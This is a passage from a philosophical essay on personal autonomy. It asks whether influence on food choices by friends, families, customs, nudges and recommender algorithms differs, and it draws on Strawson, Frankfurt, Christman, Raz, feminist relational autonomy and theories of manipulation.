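The available results can't show whether Ruth's friends or her apps influence her more, because they measure different things over different periods. For example, there is no sound way to convert a 14-percentage-point increase in people taking dessert into standard deviations of political opinion. The queue study measured whether someone added one item to a lunch, seconds after seeing another person do so. The trials of reordered menus measured the calories in an imaginary basket. X's algorithm shifted an index of political opinions over seven weeks, while parents influence their children for about eighteen years.

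The studies also make different comparisons. The EPFL partner study compared healthy company with unhealthy company, and most feed experiments compared one feed with another. None of them compared influence with no influence. An experiment could measure the influence of friends and algorithms on the same scale by showing some customers of a delivery app what their friends had ordered, showing others the usual personalised ranking, and recording the same outcome for both groups. This would still test only one way friends influence what people eat, since friends also cook for, invite and tease one another.

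The influence of peers is also hard to separate from that of algorithms because many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of users with similar histories. If people who order the same burgers as Ruth also tend to order a certain milkshake, the app may move the milkshake up her list. She has then been influenced by the habits of people she has never met and can't identify. Algorithms also influence peers, since a friend who recommends a restaurant may have found it at the top of an app. An experiment that changes a recommender therefore partly measures the influence of other users, and a study of friends may partly measure what recommenders have shown them.

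## Can a person shaped by others still be autonomous?

The continuity reply assumes that people shaped by families and customs are still in charge of their own lives. A sceptic would deny this. Suppose Ruth got her taste for burgers from her father, her worries about fast food from her sister, and her impatience after work from genes and habit. She chose none of these, and together they seem to have determined what she had for dinner.

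### The regress argument

The best-known version of this doubt is about responsibility. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do. His argument applies to Ruth's dinner as follows.

1. Ruth orders the burger because of the way she is mentally, including her cravings, habits and values.
2. To be truly responsible for ordering it, she must therefore be truly responsible for being that way, at least in the respects that matter.
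3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. She could make such a choice only in the light of preferences or ideals she already had.
5. To be responsible for the choice, she must have chosen those earlier preferences too, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

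Strawson's argument is the same whether or not past events determine everything Ruth does. If a random event in her brain had tipped her towards the burger, that would have been luck. Strawson accepts that people can change. Ruth may become someone who prefers soup, but whether she tries, and how well it goes, will depend on what she was already like. He also considers the idea that a person has a self, separate from her character, that weighs her character's promptings and then decides. That self would still decide as it does because of the way it is, so the same question comes up again.

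Strawson means a kind of responsibility so strong that it would at least make sense to reward some people with heaven and punish others with hell. He thinks people can hardly stop believing in it. In his example, a shopper with ten pounds left wants a cake and meets a charity collector on the steps of the shop. The choice feels entirely up to the shopper, even if the shopper accepts Strawson's argument. In The Believer's *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, he admits that he can't live with his conclusion from day to day, although he thinks it can be proved with certainty.

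To reach a conclusion about autonomy, the sceptic must also assume that a choice is Ruth's own only if she is ultimately responsible for the self that made it. This premise is much easier to reject than the others. In *Luck swallows everything* (Times Higher Education, 1998), Strawson notes that some philosophers consider people free agents who are not ultimately responsible for what they do. T. M. Scanlon suggests one way to develop such a view, which is that a desire may be truly part of someone because of its role in their life, whether or not they freely adopted it. Ruth never chose to love her father's cooking, but she still makes his recipes and would miss them badly, which seems enough to make the love hers.

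The sceptic's premise also sets a standard that nobody could meet, under which Ruth is no more autonomous than someone under hypnosis. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), separates ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves, from basic autonomy, the minimal status of someone who is responsible and can speak for herself. He argues that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults, because it is tied to equal political standing and to protection from people who would interfere for one's own good. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs her own life apart from her smoking.

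Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002), point out that everybody acts under influences they don't control. A theory of autonomy therefore has to explain which influences take autonomy away. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction are threats, but disagree about what makes them different from ordinary influences.

### Wanting to want the burger

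Harry Frankfurt's answer, first published in 1971, depends on the structure of a person's desires. Ruth's desire for a burger is a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about her desires, such as wishing she didn't crave burgers. Frankfurt is mainly interested in second-order volitions, which are wishes for a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a restaurant critic might want to feel a craving for fries, in order to write about it, without wanting the craving to make them eat any.

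Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wants his desire to abstain to win. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as saying that such a man can meaningfully say he is moved by "a force other than his own". The willing addict is glad of his craving, and if it faded he would do whatever he could to get it back, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel pulled both ways but has no preference about which desire wins.

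Ruth resembles the unwilling addict if she wanted her resolution to win as she ordered the burger. Her neighbour Ben eats the same burger every Friday and would be sorry to lose the taste for it. On Frankfurt's account, Ben's burger expresses his own will and Ruth's doesn't. It doesn't matter where either of them got the taste, so a taste that comes from upbringing can still be a person's own. Ben could have learned to love burgers from his mother or from a television advertisement.

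On this view, it doesn't matter where a person's desires come from, which leads to the manipulation objection. Suppose a hypnotist makes Ben crave burgers and wholeheartedly approve of the craving. Ben's desires now fit together, so he would count as autonomous, even though he seems to be acting on the hypnotist's wishes.

Frankfurt's account also faces a regress much like Strawson's. Frankfurt needs a reason to treat Ruth's second-order desire as more truly hers than her craving. Her resolution may have come from a month of dieting clips, in which case the craving she grew up with might be more truly hers. If she needs a third-order desire to approve the resolution, she will need a fourth to approve the third, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first replied by appealing to a person's decisive commitments, and later to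 her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance about them. Satisfaction can stop the regress because it is the absence of a disturbance and needs no further desire. But it doesn't solve the problem of the hypnotist, who could leave Ben entirely satisfied with his motives.

Another objection is that Frankfurt's account is too hard on people who give in to temptation. Ruth may have been weak-willed. Buss and Westlund argue that weak-willed people still authorise what they do, even when they believe they have good reason to do otherwise. This is why others can hold them accountable. Buss observes elsewhere that acting on a whim sometimes expresses what people care about better than acting after careful thought. In their model of video feeds, Kleinberg and colleagues give priority to a person's reflective self over the impulsive one. That is reasonable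 for somebody who keeps watching clips she doesn't want, but less so for somebody whose reflective self is too strict about food.

### How the desire came about

Historical accounts try to handle the hypnotist case by asking where desires came from. Gerald Dworkin keeps Frankfurt's idea of reflection on one's desires but adds that influences such as hypnosis or deception must not subvert a person's ability to reflect, a condition he calls procedural independence. Her conclusions need not differ from other people's. Ruth could decide, after thinking it over, to eat whatever her religion prescribes and still be autonomous.

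Christman asks instead how a person would respond to learning how a desire developed. In his first version of the test, a desire is authentically hers if she paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted it had she paid attention. In a later version, he asks whether she would be alienated from the desire after reflecting critically on its history. Alienation can be a negative judgment or a negative feeling.

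Ruth's craving for burgers could have either of two histories. In one, her father took her out for burgers on Fridays, and remembering this makes her like them more. In the other, a burger chain gave free meals to her primary school to create customers for life, and when she finds out at thirty, she feels used. The craving may be just as strong in both cases, but by Christman's test it belongs to her only in the first. She doesn't need to have looked into its history for it to be hers. It is enough that she wouldn't reject the craving if she did. Most people never look into the origins of their tastes, so a test that required this would exclude almost everybody.

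The test has trouble with deep influences. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student, successful and well liked, who spends a lot of time and money trying to achieve "the right look" and feels bad about herself because she hasn't. She has so thoroughly absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance that she probably wouldn't object if she learned how she acquired it. Christman's first test therefore counts her wish for the right look as her own, while Benson thinks she has clearly been damaged. Christman can reply that her reflection must also be undistorted. But then he has to explain which influences distort reflection and which merely inform it, and Buss and Westlund doubt that anyone can do so without already relying on the idea of autonomy.

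A person may also reject an origin that did her no harm. Someone who gave up meat at sixteen to impress a boy may be embarrassed by this at forty, though she has had excellent reasons for avoiding meat ever since.

### Responding to reasons

That case suggests that a desire's history may matter less than how a person can treat it now. Philosophers such as Susan Wolf, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have defended reasons-responsive accounts, on which a person governs herself only if her motives respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she does. Ruth's choice responds to some reasons, since she would order something else if the burger restaurant doubled its prices or gave forty people food poisoning. But she might respond to her own resolution only when she isn't tired, and defenders of these accounts have to specify how much responsiveness is enough.

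This approach deals well with customs such as the fish taboos of Yasawa and Komodo. On this view, it matters whether the women who followed the taboos would reconsider if a nurse they trusted showed them that a fish was safe. A person can follow her grandmother's rule and still govern herself, as long as she could stop following it for a good enough reason.

Upbringing can also destroy this ability. Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing his father's values and wholeheartedly wants to be the man he has become. JoJo could pass Frankfurt's test, but Wolf argues that he is neither free nor responsible, because his childhood has left him unable to tell right from wrong.

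Critics reply that this confuses governing oneself with governing oneself well. Buss and Westlund use the example of Othello, who kills his wife because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. They argue that even if he were too jealous to take in the evidence, he would still be the author of the murder. A more modest version of the view requires only that people can reason from their own beliefs and desires and change their minds as a result. It allows that people who are badly wrong can be autonomous, but excludes those whose education has taken away their ability to question what they were taught. Graff's account of feeds combines two of these ideas, requiring that people can act for good reasons and that their reasons cohere with their wider commitments and plans.

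### Part author of a life

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) focuses less on single desires than on the course of a life. For Raz, an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and lives there with enough food. He can decide whether to eat now or later and which ear to scratch, and no hypnotist has interfered with his desires, but he lacks an adequate range of options because all his choices are trivial.

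By this standard, Ruth's burger hardly matters. One dinner does little to determine the course of her life, unless a thousand others follow it and leave her with a body and habits she never wanted. On Raz's account, autonomy also depends on the variety of options available. If thirty of the forty restaurants that deliver to her sell burgers, she has many options but little variety. A person could therefore lose some autonomy even if her desires did not change.

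The word "partly" matters in the dispute with the sceptic because Raz doesn't expect anybody to write their life from nothing. People begin with a character and a language they didn't choose, and the question is how much they can do with these. Strawson's argument shows that nobody is the sole author of their life, but Raz never claimed that anybody was.

### Custom and individuality

The older and more demanding ideal comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. Even if the customs he follows are good, he loses by following them merely because they are customs, since people develop judgment and self-control only by exercising them. Mill worries most about conformity that involves no inner conflict, where people "like in crowds" and it does not even occur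 to them to want anything that isn't customary. Immanuel Kant similarly counted blind obedience to tradition as a failure of autonomy, along with acting on desires without caring whether one ought to (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021, *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*).

Mill accepts some social influence. He calls it absurd to expect people to live as though nobody had learned anything before they were born. He thinks young people should learn from the experience of others and, as adults, interpret it for themselves. Copying a colleague's dessert in a canteen queue might be thoughtless imitation, or it might be a sensible way to find a good one. For Mill, the difference is whether the person uses any judgment of their own.

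Communitarian philosophers object that this picture overstates how independent people are. Michael Sandel argues that people can't regard all their attachments as chosen, because some make them who they are. Charles Taylor holds that people work out their identities in conversation with others, and that even private reflection uses a language they learned from a community. Alasdair MacIntyre adds that everyone starts life as somebody's son or daughter, in a particular place, with inherited debts and expectations. If, to find out what she really wanted, Ruth tried to set aside everything her family and friends had given her, she would have nothing left to judge with.

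This is convincing as a description of how people come to have values, and it refutes the idea that an autonomous person must be able to step outside all her attachments at once. Will Kymlicka replies on behalf of liberals that autonomy requires only that a person can question any one of her attachments while relying on the others. Ruth can ask whether Sunday roasts are still a good idea while taking for granted that family meals matter, and ask about family meals another time.

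Christman thinks that even Kymlicka's reply sets the standard slightly too high, since people can't change their native language or much about their bodies. He argues that they lack autonomy only over features that they experience as an external burden and can't change, so someone who is at home in an unchosen identity has lost no autonomy. MacIntyre might accept a good deal of this, because he says that belonging to a community doesn't oblige people to accept its moral limits. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, and the remaining disagreement is largely about politics.

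### The deferential wife

Feminist philosophers distrusted the ideal of the self-sufficient individual, which seemed to them to describe a man who relied on someone else's domestic work. They proposed relational autonomy, the view that people develop and exercise autonomy through relationships, and that relationships can also damage it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected the main arguments in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Stoljar's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, quotes Jennifer Nedelsky's remark that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships", with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones.

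Relational autonomy covers two claims. The weaker claim is that relationships causally affect how autonomous a person becomes. Parents who take a child's opinions seriously help her learn to trust her own judgment, and parents who mock them undermine that trust. If Ruth's family had always told her she had no willpower, she might give up on a resolution after one burger. The stronger claim is that certain relationships are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must have real power over the important decisions in her life. If Ruth had a husband who controlled her money and movements, she would not be autonomous by Oshana's account, even if her mind were exactly as it is now.

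A fictional wife that the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973 has become the standard test of these theories. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Nobody forces her, and she is happy and proud to serve him. Many readers feel that she isn't autonomous, but these theories don't easily explain why. She approves of her deference, so she meets Frankfurt's condition. She might also approve of how she became deferential if she learned about it.

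Philosophers have responded to her in roughly two ways. Defenders of content-neutral accounts say that a person can autonomously choose anything, as long as she chooses it in the right way. Marilyn Friedman considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Friedman thinks such a choice can pass the threshold for autonomy if it reflects what the woman most deeply cares about, though she is less autonomous than someone who rejects the norms that hold her there. Uma Narayan warns against treating women as dupes. She describes a community of Sufi women in India who live in seclusion and wear veils in public. They know that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and social standing it gives them. Stricter accounts, which limit what a person can autonomously choose, invite others to overrule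 such women for their own good.

On strong substantive accounts, some choices can never be autonomous because of their content. The usual example is a preference for being subservient. The dispute has practical consequences for people with anorexia, some of whom defend their refusal to eat as an expression of their values. On a substantive account, that refusal can count as evidence that they are not competent to decide. On a content-neutral account, the fault would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the way the illness affects their thinking. It may often be possible to find such a fault, but doing so requires examining each patient's reasoning and not only what they refuse.

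Michael Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, thinks both sides face a dilemma. If autonomy means self-rule, then the wife can be autonomous, because human psychology is flexible enough for deference to be part of someone's deepest self. If theorists call her non-autonomous because her values are false, they need to explain what false values have to do with self-rule. Otherwise they are talking about having good values rather than about autonomy.

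Garnett responds by separating the choice of a life from the life chosen. The wife treats her husband's wishes as weighty reasons to act, whatever they are, whereas a patient follows a doctor's advice on the assumption that the doctor knows something about health. The wife's choice of this role may be fully autonomous, but in the life she has chosen, somebody else makes many of the decisions. Garnett compares such a life to a ghost-written book. The distinction explains why readers feel torn about her, and it doesn't depend on her being confused. It helps little with Benson's student, though, since no particular person gives her orders.

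### Learning to dislike the grapes

Jon Elster describes a process that can undermine autonomy without anyone giving orders. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that he didn't want them anyway. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox changes his mind, without noticing, to escape the discomfort of wanting something he can't have, not because he has learned anything new about the grapes.

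Suppose Ruth's cousin lives where almost every restaurant that delivers sells fried chicken, and says she has never cared for fish. If she has tried good fish and disliked it, her preference comes from ordinary learning. If she stopped wanting fish because it was never available, she resembles the fox. Her orders would look the same either way, which limits what order data, including the records of people who moved around Beijing, can show about preferences.

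Some writers treat adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to their circumstances, as clear examples of lost autonomy. The most serious cases involve oppression. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in India who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot. Yet adapting is often wise. Someone with coeliac disease who stops longing for bread is better off, and if she trained herself out of the longing on purpose, she exercised her autonomy in doing so. Serene Khader argues that even preferences formed under oppression can be compatible with autonomy. When a person's preference fits her circumstances, that is a reason to ask how it formed and to offer her more options, but not to assume that she doesn't know her own mind.

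### Which influences are compatible with autonomy

The table applies the main accounts to three cases, including a taste for burgers that Ruth got from her father and is happy with, and the burger she ordered against her resolution.

| Account | Ruth's inherited taste | The burger she had resolved not to order | The deferential wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: approval of one's own motives | Autonomous | Not autonomous, if she wanted the craving to lose | Autonomous |
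| Christman: no alienation from the desire's history | Autonomous | Not autonomous, if reflection would alienate her from the craving | Usually autonomous |
| Reasons-responsiveness | Autonomous, if she could change it for good reasons | Depends on whether she could have acted on her resolution | Disputed |
| Raz: part authorship | Autonomous | Makes little difference on its own | Depends on her options and her independence |
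| Oshana: real power over one's life | Autonomous | Autonomous, if she controls the main decisions in her life | Not autonomous |

Every account treats the inherited taste as compatible with autonomy. None requires people to have created their own values, and several hold that people get the abilities they need for autonomy from their upbringing. So the fact that other people have always shaped us doesn't show that nobody is autonomous.

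Nor does it show that every influence is harmless. Ruth and JoJo were both shaped by their fathers, and the continuity reply appeals to families and customs like theirs. A defender of recommenders who says they only do what communities have always done still needs to say which communities, because some damage people's ability to govern themselves. Theories disagree about hard cases such as the deferential wife, so the boundary is unsettled, but they agree about many easy ones.

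### What the sceptic can still say

The sceptic can challenge that agreement by asking how a father's influence differs from a hypnotist's. Four people might all love burgers, the first because a hypnotist implanted the taste, the second because a cult trained it, the third because of an advertising campaign that ran throughout childhood, and the fourth because she had burgers with her father on Fridays. Each case differs only slightly from the next, and none of the four chose the influence. Philosophers such as Derk Pereboom hold that mind control only makes obvious what is true whenever causes outside our control determine our motives.

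Defenders of autonomy can point out that hypnosis gets around a person's ability to question what she wants, while a reasonably good upbringing helps create that ability. The sceptic will reply that she didn't choose to have the ability either, and that whatever she uses to judge her upbringing came from it. This is correct, and no account of autonomy removes the problem. The remaining argument is mostly about what makes a choice one's own. Strawson would insist that ordinary people want ultimate responsibility for their choices. He has some evidence, since only two of his students rejected his argument in fifteen years. But students who agree that nobody is ultimately responsible may still think that Ruth and a hypnotised person differ in a way that matters.

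Followers of Kant add that a person who knows the causes of her decision still has to make it. Ruth could read a complete history of her appetite and would still have to choose between the burger and the soup. That shows why she can't stop seeing herself as an agent, but it doesn't refute the sceptic, who can say that her agency is an illusion she can't escape.

Scepticism does little to help defenders of recommenders, however, because it defeats the continuity reply along with the critics' argument. The sceptic also has reason to care which influences people live under. A person's childhood can leave her able or unable to change her mind about what she eats, and that difference remains even if she isn't ultimately responsible for it. To describe it, the sceptic would need most of the distinctions found in theories of autonomy, under some other name.

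## Is influence by an algorithm different from influence by a community?

According to the continuity reply, recommenders influence people in the same way as families, friends and customs do. Critics object that recommenders work largely out of sight, adjust to each user from minute to minute, and show an item because showing it tends to have the intended effect. They add that nobody can argue with a recommender. These points are all at least partly true, but each counts against the continuity reply only if communities lack that feature, and families also keep secrets and know one another's weaknesses.

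### Someone has to arrange the food

The best case that influence by an algorithm is continuous with influence by a community starts from the fact that options always come in some order. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) describe a cafeteria director who knows that order affects what people take and has four policies to choose from. She could put first the dishes she thinks would leave customers best off, arrange the dishes at random, try to make the customers as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own.

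The last policy sounds the most respectful, and it is close to what a delivery app does when it ranks restaurants by how likely the user is to order from them. Sunstein and Thaler think it is harder to carry out than it sounds. If people take whichever of the pie and the fruit comes first, there may be no fact about what they would choose on their own for the director to follow. Ruth's app has the same problem. It lists the burger restaurant first because she has often ordered from it, but she may have done so partly because it was listed first. Competition limits the director somewhat, since a cafeteria that serves healthy but horrible food will lose its customers, but it still leaves the director a good deal of choice.

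A defender of recommenders can go much further and point out that parents decide what goes on the table and religious calendars set when people fast. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that people have always lived inside structures that shape their choices, such as laws, schools and markets. Even Aristotle's school depended on scrolls and maps that affected what its members could study. If Ruth deleted her apps, her surroundings would still shape her preferences. She would eat what the corner shop had in its window, or copy her colleague Tom, as people in the canteen queue in Lausanne seem to have copied whoever stood in front of them.

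This argument shows that some order is unavoidable, but not that any particular order is. The director who wants to fatten her customers could also say that the dishes had to go somewhere. Sunstein and Thaler conclude instead that because the director can't avoid influencing people, she should ask which arrangement is best for them, while leaving them free to choose something else. A delivery company is in her position. Alphabetical order would also influence its users, in favour of restaurants whose names begin with A, but the company chose to rank by likely orders and could have chosen another rule. The need for some ranking doesn't excuse that choice and, if anything, means the company has to justify it.

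### Is a healthier menu disrespectful?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish freedom, the range of alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, the person's control over her own evaluation and deliberation (2010, quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). A nudge hardly affects the range of alternatives, but if it pushes people by some means other than rational persuasion, their actions partly reflect "the tactics of the choice architect". The researchers who rearranged the ramen menu on Deliveroo to favour lighter dishes thought their changes preserved autonomy because every dish remained available, but Hausman and Welch would say that this protects only freedom.

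Hausman and Welch argue that a mild influence can be more intrusive than an open rule. They imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice, and suppose for the sake of argument that such messages work. A viewer who then brushes his teeth has less control over what he does than a driver who resents the seat belt law but decides to wear the belt, knowing the penalty, even though nobody has threatened the viewer. Other critics dislike the attitude behind nudging. Gingerich (2015) quotes Jeremy Waldron, who finds "an element of insult" in Sunstein's advocacy of nudges.

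Hausman and Welch do not condemn all nudges. They hold that when some influence is unavoidable, it must be permissible. Some measures, such as cooling-off periods, correct for hasty judgment without favouring any option. It also matters whether a nudge distorts people's decisions more than an unplanned arrangement would have.

By these tests the ramen menu does fairly well. The prompt that offered miso broth included the number of calories customers would save, which is close to rational persuasion. The dishes had to appear in some order and each ramen had to come with some noodles, so the new order and the new default replaced influences that were already there. Hausman and Welch would still see a problem, because they think deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another even where chance would have influenced the choice just as strongly. But the old menu probably wasn't left to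 chance, since restaurants arrange dishes to sell them. A customer who objects to researchers shaping her choice therefore had some reason to object to the old menu too.

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, whereas both sides of this debate assume that nudges bypass reasoning. People tend to treat a default, or the first item on a list, as a recommendation, and following a recommendation is often sensible. One of his examples is a study in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether to order a CT scan. In one group, 54% ordered it. In a second group, who were told that somebody had already ordered the scan but that it hadn't yet taken place, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers took this for a bias, since the patient's condition was the same in both cases. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is itself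 evidence about what the patient needs. He also thinks it is reasonable for tired people to rely more on defaults, because people who can't judge well should give more weight to advice. On this view, Ruth is not irrational to look mainly at the top of the list when she comes home exhausted.

An article in The Philosophers' Magazine defends the same position and argues that arguments can mislead people as easily as nudges can, since a liar and someone who sets a bad default both give people bad reasons. The article also stresses that order effects in elections are weak and mostly sway voters who know little about the candidates or hardly care which one wins.

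Levy's defence covers only some nudges. A customer who didn't notice that the ramen came with a choice of noodles can hardly have taken the rice noodles as advice. And a recommendation is a good reason only if it means what the listener thinks it means. If Ruth takes the top place to mean "this would be good for you" when it means "you will probably order this", she has misread the evidence. Her mistake may be worse if the restaurant paid for its place. Levy would accept this, since he holds that bad defaults threaten autonomy in the same way as lies. In *Nudges to reason* (Levy 2017), he concedes to a critic that nudges which make people more receptive to evidence may threaten autonomy if used in certain ways, but he sees no special reason for concern.

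In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) agrees that people can reason well while someone nudges them, but sees a separate danger in this, because designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. For example, a restaurant might add a £40 steak to its menu so that the £24 steak looks reasonable. Customers compare the prices, draw a sensible conclusion, and buy the £24 steak, as the owner intended.

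Nudges seem to be weaker than their early supporters believed. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, reviews a comparison between published academic studies, where nudges changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, and 126 trials by two large American nudge units, where the average was 1.4 points. The second figure is more trustworthy because it includes every trial the units ran, whereas journals tend to publish the successes. Dung argues that a weaker nudge loses more of its benefit than of its moral harm. If secrecy is what makes a nudge wrong, a secret nudge that hardly works is still secret, but it has less benefit to justify it. A menu designed to nudge people towards healthier food therefore needs evidence that it works, and openness about its purpose would help.

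### Influence that people can't see

The word critics of recommenders use most often is "manipulation", and philosophers disagree about what it means. Some think it bypasses a person's reason. Others see it as pressure short of coercion, or as trickery. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her decision.

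This definition separates manipulation from open influence. A friend who argues with Ruth and a mugger who threatens her both let her know what they are doing. Lying is one kind of manipulation, and playing on somebody's guilt without letting them see it is another. Susser and colleagues say that nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they help people to think, while a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is. The cafeteria's arrangement may still be justified if the benefit outweighs the harm, though in their view manipulation always does some harm, even when the result is good. They imagine a person who has fought a bad habit all his life and wakes up one day without it. He would be pleased, but he might also be confused and suspicious, because he would no longer understand his own conduct.

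They believe that digital technology is well suited to hidden influence. Companies collect records that can reveal when a person is most vulnerable. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to internal documents, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "defeated", "useless" or like a "failure". Facebook says it never used this information to target advertisements. Apps can act on what such records show, and people who use an app every day stop noticing how it is arranged, much as people who wear glasses stop noticing them.

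Communities exert a lot of influence that people can't see. The women in the cookie experiments thought that taste and hunger mattered far more than other people's eating, and most women on Yasawa could not have explained how their taboos protected them. Nobody was concealing anything in these cases, so they don't count as manipulation on this definition. But a mother who tells her children that eating crusts will make their hair curl is manipulating them in this sense, because she is planting a false belief to get them to eat the crusts. Families often do this, usually with good intentions.

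Recommenders are only partly hidden. People who use TikTok soon learn that it chooses videos based on what they watch, and TikTok lists the signals it uses. But Ruth can't find out why this burger is at the top of her list tonight. If Tom keeps suggesting the same burger bar, she can ask around and learn that his brother owns it. She has no comparable way to check an app. So algorithms and communities differ in hiddenness only by degree, though in some cases the difference is large.

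### Fitted to one person, at the scale of millions

A cafeteria director who puts the salad in front of the lasagne does so for everybody, and the salad stays there. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that software makes this kind of influence far more powerful because it keeps rearranging the options for each person. Yeung contrasts a speed hump, which never changes and slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which uses live traffic data to suggest a route and works out a new one from the car's new position if the driver ignores a turn.

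In what Yeung calls a hypernudge, software adjusts a person's options as her behaviour and surroundings change, and in response to trends across all users. The company also receives the data and can use them for other purposes. People remain free to ignore the suggestions, just as a driver can take a speed hump fast. But Yeung notes that few search engine users look beyond the first page or two of results, although they could in theory read thousands.

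Ruth's grandmother did something similar. When Ruth refused fish as a child, her grandmother made fishcakes the next week, and when that failed she tried fishcakes with ketchup. She could read Ruth's face and knew which arguments had worked on Ruth's mother, which is better information than any delivery app has. But she had only five grandchildren to influence. A custom such as fasting in Lent reaches millions of people but is much the same for each of them. Recommenders adjust to each person as a relative does, while reaching as many people as a religion, and no older influence seems to have done both.

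Yeung thinks this reach is what makes the technology so troubling. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas a single change by Facebook can affect millions of users at once. In one case, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people without telling them, to test whether the emotions in other people's posts would change what they posted themselves. Reach matters in politics, since a small influence on each person can change many votes. It is less obvious that it matters to Ruth, because the number of other people looking at personalised lists doesn't affect whether her choice of dinner is her own.

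There is also little evidence for Yeung's claim that hypernudges are extraordinarily strong. Most of the experiments on feeds found small effects or none. Google Maps is a hypernudge that follows the driver's every move, yet hardly anyone resents it, presumably because the driver typed in the destination. Ruth never told her delivery app that she wanted to eat less fast food this month, and the app steers her toward the order she is most likely to place. Constant adjustment makes an influence better at reaching its goal, so whether it should worry anybody depends on whose goal it is. *Online Manipulation*, a chapter in a collection edited by Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk, takes a compatible view, listing personalisation, opacity and lack of user control among the factors that can make manipulation more effective or harder to avoid.

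### Influence that occurs because it works

Susser and colleagues require a manipulator to have an intention, and with a recommender it is hard to say whose intention that would be. Graff considers the company, its employees and the software. Most philosophers who write about group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals, and a company's public statements are too carefully controlled to reveal much about its intentions. Each employee may have worked on a small part of the system without foreseeing the result. Graff thinks the claim that software has intentions is too controversial to use as the basis for regulation.

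One solution is to define manipulation as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, whether or not it is intended. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* explains why this is too broad. In its example, someone triggers a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses Daniel's reason, but the other person has not manipulated him.

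Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulative Machines*, propose a condition that excludes Daniel's case but still allows machines to manipulate. What a person or machine does can be manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence the target, or others like them, in that way. The person who upset Daniel would have behaved the same way if it hadn't affected him. By contrast, Ruth's video app plays her a clip of cheese fries partly because similar clips tend to keep people like her watching. If those clips tended to bore such people, the app would have shown her something else. Nobody at the company needs to have thought about Ruth or cheese fries. Pepp and colleagues are tentative, and lean towards saying that people should change their concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines, rather than that the ordinary concept already covers them.

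Graff thinks the proposal is on the right track but is hard to apply to complex software, because engineers often can't explain why a neural network produced a given result. This may be a smaller problem than it seems. Although nobody can explain why a particular clip reached Ruth at 8.40 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that the company trained its system to predict watch time can explain why it shows clips that hold attention.

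A bigger difficulty is that the condition applies to nearly everything a recommender does. If the app had put the lentil soup first because Ruth was likely to order it and enjoy it, that recommendation too would have occurred because of its tendency to influence her. Pepp and colleagues offer only a necessary condition for manipulation, so they needn't call the soup recommendation manipulative. But the condition can't by itself separate harmful recommendations from helpful ones.

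Customs can meet the condition as well. Suppose members of a sect refuse to speak to anyone who leaves, and sects without this rule lost their members and disappeared. The rule would then exist today partly because it keeps people in, even if no living member sees it that way. The fish taboos on Yasawa may have lasted for a similar reason, if families that followed them had fewer poisonings. Recommenders differ from customs in their speed and their standard of success. A custom may take generations to spread and has to suit people's lives well enough to last that long, although the taboos in Komodo show that harmful customs can last too. A recommender can test thousands of clips in an afternoon against a single measure such as watch time.

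### How a recommender could learn to change tastes

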